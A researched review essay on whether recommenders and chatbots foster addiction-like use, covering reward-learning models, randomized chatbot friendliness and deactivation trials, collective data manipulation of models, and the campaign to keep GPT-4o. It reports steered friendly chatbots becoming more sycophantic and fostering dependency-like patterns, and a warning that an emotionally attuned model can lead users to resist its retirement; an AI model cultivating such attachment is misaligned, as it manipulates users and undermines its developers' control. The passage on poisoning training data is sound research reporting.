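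Leigh Panlilio and colleagues tried this with cocaine in 2007 and found ordinary blocking, contrary to the prediction. In *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*, Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014) thought nicotine would be a better test because it increases the brief bursts of dopamine that are thought to signal errors, while cocaine tends to inhibit the firing of dopamine neurons. They trained 134 rats with food or nicotine. For ten days, one cue came either with the reward or separately from it, and for four more days a second cue always came with the reward. They then measured how much the rats would press a lever just to turn on the second cue. If 50% of the presses were on the working lever, that would mean the rats had learned nothing about that cue.

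| Reward | First cue had predicted the reward | First cue had not predicted it |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 59% | 69% |
| Nicotine | 57% | 55% |

Blocking occurred with food but not with nicotine. However, the nicotine rats learned little about the second cue even when nothing should have blocked it, so blocking could hardly have reduced their learning further. Jaffe and colleagues then looked at the seven rats that had responded most to the first nicotine cue. These rats' share of presses fell from 91% for the first cue to 74% for the second, which was not a statistically significant drop. In the eight comparable food rats, it fell significantly, from 92% to 66%.

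In 2021, Redish described this result as exactly what his model predicted. That seems too generous, since with only seven rats even a real drop could easily fail to reach statistical significance. In another experiment, rats learned that two levers gave equal doses of cocaine, and then had only one of them, which now gave smaller doses. According to the 2004 model, that lever should have gained value with every dose, but the results contradicted this. Redish now suggests that this runaway growth in value occurs only in the minority of animals and people who become addicted.

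### Could software have a similar effect?

A feed or chatbot has no equivalent of *D*. It affects the brain only through what people see and hear, so they can learn to predict its rewards. A funny video may raise dopamine, but the hundredth equally funny video should not produce the same prediction error as the first.

A system that keeps adapting might avoid this. Suppose a feed keeps learning about its user, so that each session is better than the user expected by a small amount ε. The prediction error is then always ε, and the value of opening the app rises by αε per session, just as the value of taking the drug rises by α*D* per dose in the drug model.

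This hypothesis has an obvious difficulty. A drug with a *D* of 0.025 keeps producing errors without becoming more enjoyable. With the same numbers as before, a feed would have to become twice as rewarding over 400 sessions to have the same effect. That might happen for a while with a new user whose tastes the feed is still learning, but the supply of good videos is limited, and people get bored. The effect could last longer if the feed also changed users' tastes so that they enjoyed the available content more, as simulated recommenders have done.

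A 2007 model of gambling by Redish and colleagues suggests another possible mechanism. A win raised the value that a simulated gambler placed on gambling, but after a loss the gambler classed the situation as a different kind. Losses therefore didn't cancel wins, and near misses and surprise wins had an especially strong effect. Someone who finds nothing good in a feed could likewise put it down to a slow day and expect just as much tomorrow.

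A company could test the adaptation hypothesis by freezing the recommender for a random group of users while letting it keep adapting for everyone else. The company would ask users before each session how good they expected it to be, and afterwards how good it was. If continued adaptation acts like *D*, users with the adapting feed should keep finding sessions better than they expected long after the others have stopped.

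### Likes and the timing of posts

Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, tested reward learning on more than a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and three forums, one each for men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. They treated likes as a reward for posting, like the food a rat gets for pressing a lever.

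In this model, a user decides how long to wait before posting again. Posting in quick succession takes effort, but waiting means missing out on likes. The more likes a user has been getting, the more they miss each day they don't post, so they should post sooner. The model updates both the waiting time and the expected rate of likes with a reward prediction error.

On Instagram, the gap between posts was about 18%, or roughly eight hours, shorter when users had been getting likes at a high rate than at a low one. On the forums it was 8% to 18% shorter. The learning model explained the timing of posts better than a model without learning for about 70% of Instagram users. Posting by the other 30% or so hardly depended on likes.

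Likes and posting could rise together for reasons other than learning. Someone on holiday, for example, may post more and get more likes because they have better photographs to share. Lindström and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 176 people posted memes for 25 minutes and received likes that the researchers had set in advance. People waited about 11% longer between posts when each post got 0–9 likes than when it got 10–19.

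This is good evidence that likes affect how often people post, but it doesn't show harm, since a baker who opens earlier when business is good is also responding to reward. Lindström and colleagues say that their data don't address whether heavy use is addictive. They also studied posting, while many people mostly scroll. The likes came, or appeared to come, from other users, though a platform can influence how many likes a post gets by deciding how many people see it.

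### How much use do people regret in advance?

In a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song offered some participants money to use social media less for a limited time (*Digital Addiction*, 2022). These participants still used it less after the payments ended, which suggests that using social media now makes people want to use it more later.

Economists call this effect of past use on later use "habit formation", but the experiment doesn't show habit in the devaluation sense, where people carry on even after the reward loses its value. Someone may return to an app more often because they have learned to enjoy it or have friends there, and would stop at once if it became dull.

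Allcott and colleagues also let some participants limit their own future screen time, and these limits reduced use substantially. People who always did what they planned would have no reason to restrict themselves, so this suggests that people expected to use social media more than they wanted to.

A common pattern in how people value delayed rewards can produce this conflict. In the version that Redish describes, a reward of size *A* after a delay *d* has a present value of

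*A* / (1 + *kd*)

where a larger *k* means more impatience. Suppose half an hour of videos at bedtime is worth 6, feeling rested the next day is worth 10, and *k* is 1 per day. A week ahead, the videos are worth 6/8, or 0.75, and the rest is worth 10/9, or about 1.11, so the person plans to sleep. At bedtime, the videos are worth 6 and the rest only 10/2, or 5, so the person watches. A week ahead, a screen-time limit looks like a good idea, and on the night itself it is a nuisance.

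Allcott and colleagues built these effects into an economic model and estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use. Participants seemed to underestimate these problems and to pay little attention to habit formation. According to Technology Decisions' *Digital addiction is real*, people who received the payments or limits said they were less likely to lose sleep or use their phones to procrastinate.

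The 31% estimate depends on the model's assumptions, including the disputable one that people's plans show what they really want. It is a share of use, so it doesn't mean that a third of people are addicted. In a Brookings Institution policy brief also called *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) attribute about a third of social media use to digital addiction. They draw on the same 2020 experiment, so their figure restates the earlier one rather than replicating it. The products have changed a great deal since that experiment.

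### Is it addiction?

Psychiatrists recognise addictions that don't involve a drug. The American Psychiatric Association moved gambling disorder into the same group as substance use disorders in 2013. The World Health Organization's current classification of diseases, ICD-11, also includes gaming disorder. To be diagnosed, a person must have impaired control over gaming, give it increasing priority over other interests and daily activities, and continue or escalate despite negative consequences. The pattern must also seriously impair their life, normally for at least 12 months, so long hours alone don't qualify. ICD-11 has no equivalent diagnosis for social media or chatbots.

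A definition of addiction needs to include harm, because persistence despite pain or danger can also be admirable. Redish mentions Kerri Strug, who vaulted on a sprained ankle at the 1996 Olympics, and Osip Mandelstam, who kept writing poetry after Stalin sent him to the gulag. He prefers to define addiction as a harmful dysfunction, in which a decision-making process goes wrong and does enough damage to need treatment. Scientists can investigate the process, but judging the damage is up to society. *Rethinking computational models of addiction* (2025) objects that models based on prediction errors reduce addiction to a pathological compulsion and may misrepresent what it is like to live with.

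Brain scans can show whether heavy users, on average, respond differently from other people to likes or notifications, but not whether they are addicted. A response in the brain's reward areas is not itself a sign of addiction, since food, money and likes all produce one. A difference between heavy and light users also wouldn't show whether it came before the heavy use or after. Robinson and Berridge make the same point about drugs, noting that some studies have found fewer of a certain type of dopamine receptor in people with addictions, but that heavy drug use could have caused the loss.

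Results also depend on the setting. Flight attendants who smoke typically don't crave cigarettes on a long flight until the plane nears its destination and they will soon be able to smoke. For the same reason, a heavy phone user's brain might look normal in a scan taken when no phone is available. Many of the studies are also small. Linnet reviews one that compared 15 people with gambling disorder with 16 healthy people and found a stronger response to expected wins, and another with 12 in each group that found a weaker response to actual wins. Both results fit the idea of more wanting and less liking, but neither study followed people from before they began to gamble. To find out whether heavy use changes the brain, researchers would need to scan people, assign some of them at random to cut down, and scan everyone again.

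Users' own descriptions aren't a reliable guide to whether they are addicted. *Overestimates of social media addiction are common but costly* (Anderson and Wood, 2025) reports a survey of American Instagram users in which about 18% agreed at least somewhat that they were addicted, but only about 2% reported symptoms that put them at risk of addiction. Anderson and Wood think that much frequent use is habit, and that calling it addiction can do harm. When they led users to think of their own use as an addiction, the users felt less able to control it.

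The 2% and the 31% are compatible. If most people spend somewhat longer on social media than they planned, self-control problems can account for a large share of total use even though very few people have symptoms of addiction. Those few may need treatment, but a screen-time limit or fewer notifications may be enough for everyone else.

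## What trials with AI users have found

Robinson and Berridge distinguished wanting from liking mostly through studies of rats and drug users. A large trial has measured something similar in people who talk to chatbots. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) gave some people a chatbot that tried to befriend them and others a more distant one. Over four weeks, the friendly chatbot lost most of its advantage in how engaging people found it, while people became sadder about their conversations ending.

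### Adjusting how friendly a chatbot is

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers that each compute new numbers from the last. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations at one layer:

*h*′ = *h* + λ*v*

Here *h* is the original activations, *v* is the steering vector and λ is a multiplier that sets its strength and direction. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. At λ = 1 it jokes, expresses emotion, talks about itself and claims to have had experiences. At λ = −1 it is formal and impersonal.

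To find *v*, the researchers used about 16,000 training examples, each pairing a reply that seeks a relationship with one that avoids it. Training adjusted *v* until adding it made the first kind of reply more likely and subtracting it made the second more likely. They applied *v* to Llama-3.1-70B, a model whose inner workings Meta lets anyone modify.

The researchers steered the model instead of instructing it to be friendly, because users can undo such instructions. In simulated conversations, a user asked the chatbot partway through to act like a close friend, or more like a tool. Models that relied on instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point. If lonely participants could have talked a cold chatbot into being warm, the difference between the groups would soon have disappeared.

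### Four weeks of conversation

The main trial enrolled 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the population in age, gender and race. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of five values of λ from −1 to 1. They also randomized whether people discussed personal and emotional topics or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. People talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. In a second trial, 1,506 others had one session and answered more questions about a month later.

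Random assignment supports a causal claim because people who were already lonely, or already fond of AI, should be spread evenly across the groups. Dropout didn't differ between groups, and 91% of those who began the conversations reached the last one, so dropout probably didn't upset that balance.

The table compares the relationship-seeking versions (λ above zero) with the relationship-avoiding ones (λ below zero). Every outcome is on a scale from 0 to 100.

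| Outcome | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations had finished | +6.0 |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Belief that AI is actually conscious | +4.9 |

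Friendliness made the chatbot more appealing but did not make it seem more useful, and the added appeal faded. People found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the others in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth.

About half of this narrowing came from people finding the friendly chatbot less engaging over time. Its engagingness fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points in all. The cold chatbot's rose by 0.19 points per session as people grew to like it more. A company that compared the two on first impressions would overestimate how much its users would prefer the friendly one a month later.

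Kirk and colleagues' main measure of wanting was sadness at the end of the week's conversations, which they called separation distress. It rose by an average of 1.9 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster for the relationship-seeking ones. But people also felt less understood each week, most of all by the friendly versions. In a good friendship, one would expect people to feel better understood as they grew more attached.

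### The most effective dose

Ratings for engagement and attachment, and intentions to seek AI companionship again, were highest at a friendliness setting of λ = 0.5. The friendlier setting of λ = 1 put people off. The researchers compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human.

They also scored 100 commercial models released between 2023 and 2025. Relationship-seeking behaviour had increased by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale, and the median 2025 model matched a λ of about 0.28. If these results carry over to commercial products, a company that tunes a chatbot for engagement has a reason to make it somewhat friendlier still, but to stop before it becomes cloying. Tests for obviously excessive friendliness would then miss the versions that engage users most.

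### No gain in well-being

After a month, people who had talked to relationship-seeking versions were, on average, no better or worse off than those who had talked to relationship-avoiding ones. The difference in emotional health, which combined measures of depression, anxiety and general well-being, was 0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of error of 0.05. The difference in social health, based on loneliness and social connection, was 0.04 and not statistically significant. The margins are narrow, so the trial probably didn't miss a large average effect.

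Conversations with the friendly versions left people in a slightly better mood, but the effect shrank over the month. People who discussed emotional topics ended up with worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. The emotional conversations may not have caused harm, since people who had them for a month were about the same as people in the single-session trial, while those who discussed policy were slightly better off. This comparison is weaker, though, because people were not randomly assigned between the two trials.

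The well-being result is also limited because everyone in the main trial talked to some version of the chatbot. Random assignment can therefore isolate the effect of friendliness, but not the effect of using a chatbot compared with not using one.

### How close is this to dependence?

Kirk and colleagues also estimated whether each person's liking for the chatbot and separation distress had gone up or down over the month. Both rose for 45% of people and both fell for 18%. Another 14% liked the chatbot more without becoming more distressed. The remaining 23% liked it less but became more distressed, a pattern the researchers describe as a signal of dependency formation.

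The pattern was more common among people who got a friendly version than among those who got a cold one, by roughly 4 percentage points, or about one extra person in every 23. Among people who discussed emotional topics with a friendly version, there was about one extra case for every 11 people, compared with people who debated policy with a cold version.

"Dependency" is a strong word for this pattern. The classification used only the direction of each trend, so someone whose liking fell by a point while their sadness rose by a point would count as dependent. The pattern also doesn't show that anyone found the chatbot hard to give up, because the researchers paid people to continue and nobody was trying to stop.

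The rise in distress came mainly in the last week, so it has another possible explanation. Each Friday, participants rated the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". In the first three weeks they were losing the chatbot only for the weekend, but in the fourth they were losing it for good. The greater loss may have made them sadder even if they were no more attached to the chatbot than before.

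Sadness is also an imperfect measure of wanting, because people can't always report what they want, as the experiment with cocaine users suggested. This makes the trial's one behavioural test especially useful. At the end, participants learned that the servers would shut down and could either say goodbye to their chatbot or leave at once. They earned nothing extra for staying, but 44% said goodbye. Moderately friendly versions drew the most goodbyes, but the coldest version also drew many, and the friendly and cold versions did not differ significantly overall.

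The stronger evidence of a lasting change is that a month with a friendly version raised people's stated intention to seek AI companionship. A single session had no significant effect a month later. The month-long exposure therefore caused a shift in preferences, at least in what people say. Flattery may explain part of the shift, because steering the model towards relationships also made it much more sycophantic in the team's tests. The trial can't fully separate the appeal of a friend from the appeal of someone who agrees with you.

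### Heavy use in the OpenAI and MIT trial

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran another four-week trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). It included 981 people and more than 300,000 messages. The researchers randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with a more engaging voice. They also varied whether the conversations were personal, impersonal or open-ended. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

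In the revised version of the paper, none of the assigned conditions had a significant effect. The first version described some differences between voice and text, so news reports based on it are out of date. The trial could easily have missed a difference as small as a tenth of a standard deviation, because each voice or text group had about a third of the participants.

People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whatever their assigned condition. This is a correlation, because Fang and colleagues randomized the type of chatbot but let people decide how long to use it. Someone who has just gone through a break-up may be lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more, without the chatbot causing any of the loneliness. To find out what heavy use does, researchers would have to randomize the amount of use.

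### Taking the chatbot away

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 of them to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 to give them up for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services and checked for ChatGPT messages that people sent from other devices.

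About 84% of these people said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection.

Even so, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group, enough to move a person of average loneliness from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. The 14-day group also reported more in-person contact and more social support. Time spent socializing was not significantly higher on average, but the gap between the groups widened over the two weeks. Working time, mood and wider well-being didn't change.

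Some participants said they asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues when they would otherwise have asked a chatbot. About 8% of the 14-day group's written answers mentioned turning to people in this way, and 19% described seeking more interaction generally. But 42% reported little or no change in their social lives, so the average probably reflects a larger effect on a minority.

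This is fairly good evidence that AI assistants displace some human contact, even when users aren't attached to them. Asking ChatGPT how long to roast a chicken is quicker than phoning your mother, but you miss whatever else you would have talked about. A company that scored its assistant only on whether it answered the question would not notice this loss.

One weakness is that participants knew which group they were in. People who give up AI for two weeks may expect to become more sociable, and behave or answer survey questions accordingly. The one-day group was meant to reduce this problem but can't have removed it. Dropout was also uneven, with 86% of the 14-day group completing the final survey and only 74% of the one-day group. If the people who left the one-day group were its less lonely members, the effect would look larger than it was. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for dropout in several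 ways and got similar results, though such adjustments depend on what researchers know about the people who left.

Two weeks after the experiment, the 14-day group was still less lonely than the one-day group, now by 0.16 standard deviations. The larger gap may not mean the effect grew, since only 442 people answered the follow-up and the researchers analysed its data differently.

It is not clear why the effect lasted. The 14-day group said they were using AI much less than the other group. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, there was no significant difference between the groups in messages, sessions or time. People apparently thought they had cut back more than they had. They may have kept up the phone calls and lunches they started during the break after going back to ChatGPT.

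The experiment is a limited test of dependence because the researchers accepted only people who would give up AI for $40 a week. Those who found that hardest to imagine presumably said no. Of the people in the 14-day group who completed the final survey, 81% kept to the rules throughout. So most of these volunteers could stop when paid to, but the experiment doesn't show how difficult they found it. Going back to ChatGPT afterwards doesn't indicate dependence either, because people also go back to things that are useful.

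Loneliness fell more among people who had held their accounts longer, while the amount of daily use made no difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over time. This fits mutual domestication well, but people who signed up early may also differ from later users in other ways.

### Companions and loneliness

People who use chatbots for company are probably the most likely to become attached to them, and most of the evidence about these users is observational. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025; final version in *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, a service where people design characters and talk to them. Of these users, 244 also shared their chat histories.

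People with smaller social networks were more likely to use the chatbots for companionship, and those who did so reported lower well-being. The association was stronger among people who used the chatbots intensively, confided in them more or had little support from other people. A company's retention figures could be highest for these users.

Diyi Yang, whose lab ran the study, told Stanford University (2026) that "in many cases, people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". That may be true, but a survey taken at one time can't establish it. Lonely people have more reason to look for a companion, and the survey found that people with fewer friends were more likely to do so.

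*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries. Loneliness predicted later use of chatbots for companionship, and that use predicted later loneliness. If both effects are real, they form a loop that would keep people using chatbots without making them happier. But the study did not randomize anyone, so the pattern could have another cause. Losing a job, for example, could make a person both lonelier and more inclined to talk to a chatbot for months afterwards.

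Randomized trials of companion chatbots have had less alarming results. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), 183 people either talked to a companion chatbot or played word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on their social health or relationships. With so few people, the trial could only have detected a fairly large effect.

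Brief conversations may also help at the time. De Freitas and colleagues found that AI companions reduce loneliness. But in an experiment by Li and colleagues, summarised in beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, daily contact with a randomly chosen human peer reduced loneliness more than a highly supportive chatbot did. A chatbot can therefore be better than no contact at all and still leave someone worse off if it replaces contact with a person.

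The clearest benefits come from a therapy chatbot, which Dartmouth researchers tested on 210 people with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at risk of an eating disorder. It reduced their symptoms, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbot effectively treats depression, anxiety, eating disorders*. The comparison group was waiting for access, so some of the improvement may have come from getting any help at all. Ordinary assistants don't seem to do as well. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), people talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, most of them about their health, career or relationships. They often took the advice, but it didn't improve their well-being.

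### Is chatbot addiction real?

Some people think they are addicted to chatbots. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 334 Reddit entries about addictive chatbot use and found people absorbed in role-play, people attached to a companion, and people who couldn't stop asking questions. These accounts are useful because they describe people trying and failing to stop, which the trials didn't observe. But people who post about addiction have already decided that they are addicted, and their posts can't be used to estimate how common the problem is.

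When Replika removed erotic role-play from its companions, users reported grief, anger and distress. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (2026) compares these reactions to withdrawal but acknowledges that they may not amount to a diagnosable condition. Grief is weak evidence of addiction, however, because people also grieve when a friend moves away.

Questionnaires produce the most dramatic figures. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026) cites a survey of 1,000 users in which 76% showed light to moderate dependence. The review also warns that such scales can mix up emotional and functional dependence. Functional dependence, such as an accountant's reliance on spreadsheets, doesn't necessarily need treatment.

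Researchers have often built AI addiction scales by taking the criteria for gambling, gaming or internet addiction and substituting AI, as *Addicted, attached, or just delegating* (2026) describes. This makes it too easy to find an addiction. If a questionnaire covers only preoccupation, cravings and distress, the answers will look like symptoms even when the person is just busy with a useful new tool. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, question whether "ChatGPT addiction" is a valid concept. To justify a diagnosis, researchers would have to show that chatbot use seriously impairs some people's lives and that existing conditions don't explain the problem.

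The evidence for attachment has a similar weakness. Kirk and colleagues' measure of reliance, for example, includes whether people had used information from the chatbot or acted on its advice that week, so someone who tried a recipe it suggested would score higher. Attachment between people usually involves more, such as turning to a particular person for comfort and not accepting a substitute.

The editorial *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* (2026) proposes that strong attachment isn't a problem in itself, and that researchers should look for people who can't adapt when a particular AI relationship changes and whose daily lives suffer as a result. This is a better question than how attached people are, but the editorial presents it as a hypothesis to test.

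Critics are right that no one has established chatbot addiction as a distinct disorder, but the Reddit accounts could still be true, and a harm can matter without a diagnosis. Zhao and colleagues found a negative effect on users who mostly wanted help with their work.

### What each design can establish

The studies seem to conflict partly because they answer different questions.

| Design | Wanting | Liking | Dependence | Harm |
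|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning friendlier or colder chatbots (Kirk and colleagues) | Effect of friendliness on reported sadness and intentions | Effect of friendliness, and how it changes over a month | Early signs at most, since people were paid to continue | Effect of friendliness on well-being, but not of using AI at all |
| Assigning voice, text and topics (Fang and colleagues) | Not measured separately | Not a main outcome | Effect of each condition on reported dependence; only a correlation for heavy use | Effect of each condition on loneliness; only a correlation for heavy use |
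| Taking AI away (Zhao and colleagues) | Not measured | Not measured | Whether paid volunteers can stop | Effect of a two-week break on loneliness and social contact |
| Surveying companion users (Zhang and colleagues) | Not measured separately | Not measured separately | Which users may be at risk | Association with well-being, in either causal direction |
| Collecting users' accounts (Shen and colleagues) | What craving feels like to those who report it | What attracted them | That some people say they can't stop, but not how many | Costs that people blame on chatbots |

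A trial to test for dependence would combine the first and third designs. Researchers would randomly assign people a friendlier or colder chatbot, let them use it as much as they liked for several months, and then ask everyone to stop. If people with the friendlier version found it harder to stop, went back to it sooner, and had given up more sleep or time with friends, despite enjoying it no more than the others did, that would be much stronger evidence of dependence than a rise in sadness during the last week of a paid study.

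## How users shape systems and push back

Lara kept soap operas off her Netflix profile because she knew the recommender would learn from them. Engineers often assume that people's reactions to an item show what they think of it. If people act like Lara, they may like a song to instruct the algorithm rather than to express an opinion of the song.

### Playing to the algorithm

A user might scroll past a video she wants to watch in order to change what the recommender shows her next. Suppose a cat video is worth 1 to her. If she watches it, she expects to see only cat videos afterwards, worth 0.5 each. If she scrolls past, she expects a mixture worth 0.8 each. Over the next ten videos, watching gives her 1 + 10 × 0.5, or 6, while scrolling past gives her 10 × 0.8, or 8. Scrolling past is better if she plans at least four videos ahead. So users have horizons too, and a long one can make it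 worthwhile to influence the recommender.

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested whether people do this. They built a music player and analysed how 657 people used it in two five-minute sessions. The player chose songs at random, so nothing people did affected what they heard, and only the instructions differed. Half the participants expected personal recommendations at the end, while the rest thought the study was about the general public's taste. Before the second session, the researchers told some people that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to how long they listened, and told the rest nothing new.

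People who thought ratings mattered gave a like or dislike to 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for people who thought listening time mattered. Those who expected recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than those who didn't, and skipped three more within the first five seconds. The people expecting recommendations seem to have hurried through the songs to teach the player their taste, even though this meant hearing less of the music they liked.

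Participants may have followed hints in the instructions, but that can't explain why people told about listening time gave three fewer ratings than people told nothing, since their instructions didn't mention ratings. The effect of expecting recommendations is harder to interpret, because people may try harder when they will get something out of a task.

About 47% of participants described behaving strategically when asked about their own accounts. This figure is rough because ChatGPT classified the answers in ten separate sessions and the results varied widely. One participant loved punk and wanted more of it, so they gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated. Another sometimes left YouTube videos playing in an empty room to stay unpredictable.

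The thumbs-up for Blink-182 may get that listener more punk, but it also goes into the training data as a vote for the song, so the recommender may suggest it to other people with similar tastes. Collecting more data won't correct such errors if many people make them in the same direction.

Users' behaviour also depends on what they believe about the algorithm, so it can change when the algorithm does. Suppose a company tests a new version and likes go up. Users may prefer the new suggestions, or they may be liking more things to steer the recommender away from suggestions they dislike. Cen and colleagues point out that the company would probably release the new version in either case.

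The experiment shows that people try to steer recommendations, but the researchers didn't test whether anyone's efforts got them better suggestions. On a real platform, people also have to guess what the algorithm responds to.

### How a small group can influence a model

A single user can adjust their own feed but has almost no effect on the model behind everyone's feeds, because one person's data is a tiny share of the total. A coordinated group can do more. For example, some social media users share screenshots of harmful posts instead of the posts themselves, so that the algorithm won't promote the originals. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) shows how large a group needs to be to change what a model learns.

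In their model, a share α of the population agrees to change its data in the same way. A company then trains a classifier, a program that assigns labels, on everybody's data. Suppose some freelancers want a job platform to label them as skilled in web design. They agree to put a rare mark in their résumés, such as an unusual character, and to pair it with that label. They succeed to the extent that the classifier gives the label to any résumé with the mark. If the classifier is as accurate as possible on its training data, the success rate *S* satisfies

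*S* ≥ 1 − Δξ(1 − α)/α

Here ξ is the share of ordinary résumés that already carry the mark. Δ, which is at most 1, measures how strongly the ordinary data favour a different label for marked résumés.

Suppose one ordinary résumé in 10,000 has the mark and Δ is 1. To reach a 90% success rate, the group needs to make up only about 0.1% of the population. A group this small is enough because its members only have to outnumber the other people who use the mark, in this case by about ten to one.

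Hardt and colleagues tested whether a group of users could steer a model by changing their own data. They trained a language model on almost 30,000 résumés from a freelancing platform to label them with ten IT skills. When group members could change both their résumés and the labels, they succeeded almost every time with fewer than 100 altered résumés. When they could change only the text, they needed a few hundred. The better the model was trained, the fewer people the group needed.

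Music fans could use a similar method. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) used a recommender model released by a major streaming platform to simulate fans who add an artist's song at carefully chosen places in their playlists. A summary in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports that groups controlling less than 0.01% of the training data could get a song up to 40 times more recommendations than songs about as common in the data. Recommendations of other songs stayed largely the same.

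Neither study had to organize a real group. Fans and freelancers have to find one another and agree on a plan, and each may be tempted to let the others do the work. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) notes that later research has taken up this free-riding problem. Several groups may also try to influence the same system, and *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) examines how the outcome depends on the groups' sizes and how closely their aims agree.

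Companies can also fight back with filters, but a filter designed to catch spammers might remove a fan club's playlists as well. Security researchers call a hostile version of this technique data poisoning, and the same mathematics works equally well for harmful purposes.

Even a successful group of users changes only what the model learns. The company still decides what score to optimize and which models to offer, so users who want to change those decisions have to pressure the company.

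### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025, the company replaced it with GPT-5. Willison (2025) noted at the time that ordinary accounts lost the older models as soon as they received GPT-5. Old conversations with GPT-4o then opened in the new model.

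Users protested immediately, many under the hashtag #keep4o. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, whose writer said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Others said they had cancelled their subscriptions, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*.

The day after GPT-5's launch, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers and to "watch usage to determine how long to support it". By 12 August, all paying users could select it again, and Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. In a post quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*, he admitted that the company had underestimated how much some of GPT-4o's qualities mattered to people.

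The service that paying users got back was slightly different. In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models during a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had chosen.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. It also said that feedback from people who had wanted GPT-4o back shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had improved personalities, better support for creative work, and settings for warmth and enthusiasm.

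The 0.1% figure probably understates the model's following. OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying users, so if the company counted everyone who used ChatGPT, the share was higher among those who could choose GPT-4o. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so even 0.1% could be several hundred thousand people.

Some ChatGPT users prepared for the loss of GPT-4o by building their own versions, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT as planned but kept it in its API, which lets developers build on its models.

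The campaign to save GPT-4o was still active in October 2026. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 described a new proposal that OpenAI publish the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it, in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). OpenAI was due to withdraw the oldest API version on 23 October. The remaining versions are due to leave the API on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

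### Who was steering whom?

The campaign to bring back GPT-4o can look like ordinary customer pressure. The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to a declining service, leaving ("exit") and complaining ("voice"). GPT-4o's users did both. OpenAI restored the model within days and made its successors warmer, so the users got much of what they asked for.

But OpenAI's training may have helped create the attachment people were defending. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model optimized for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its retirement. In a post quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's Sam Altman brings back GPT-4o and boosts GPT-5 limits*, Altman described the attachment as "different and stronger" than people's attachment to earlier technology.

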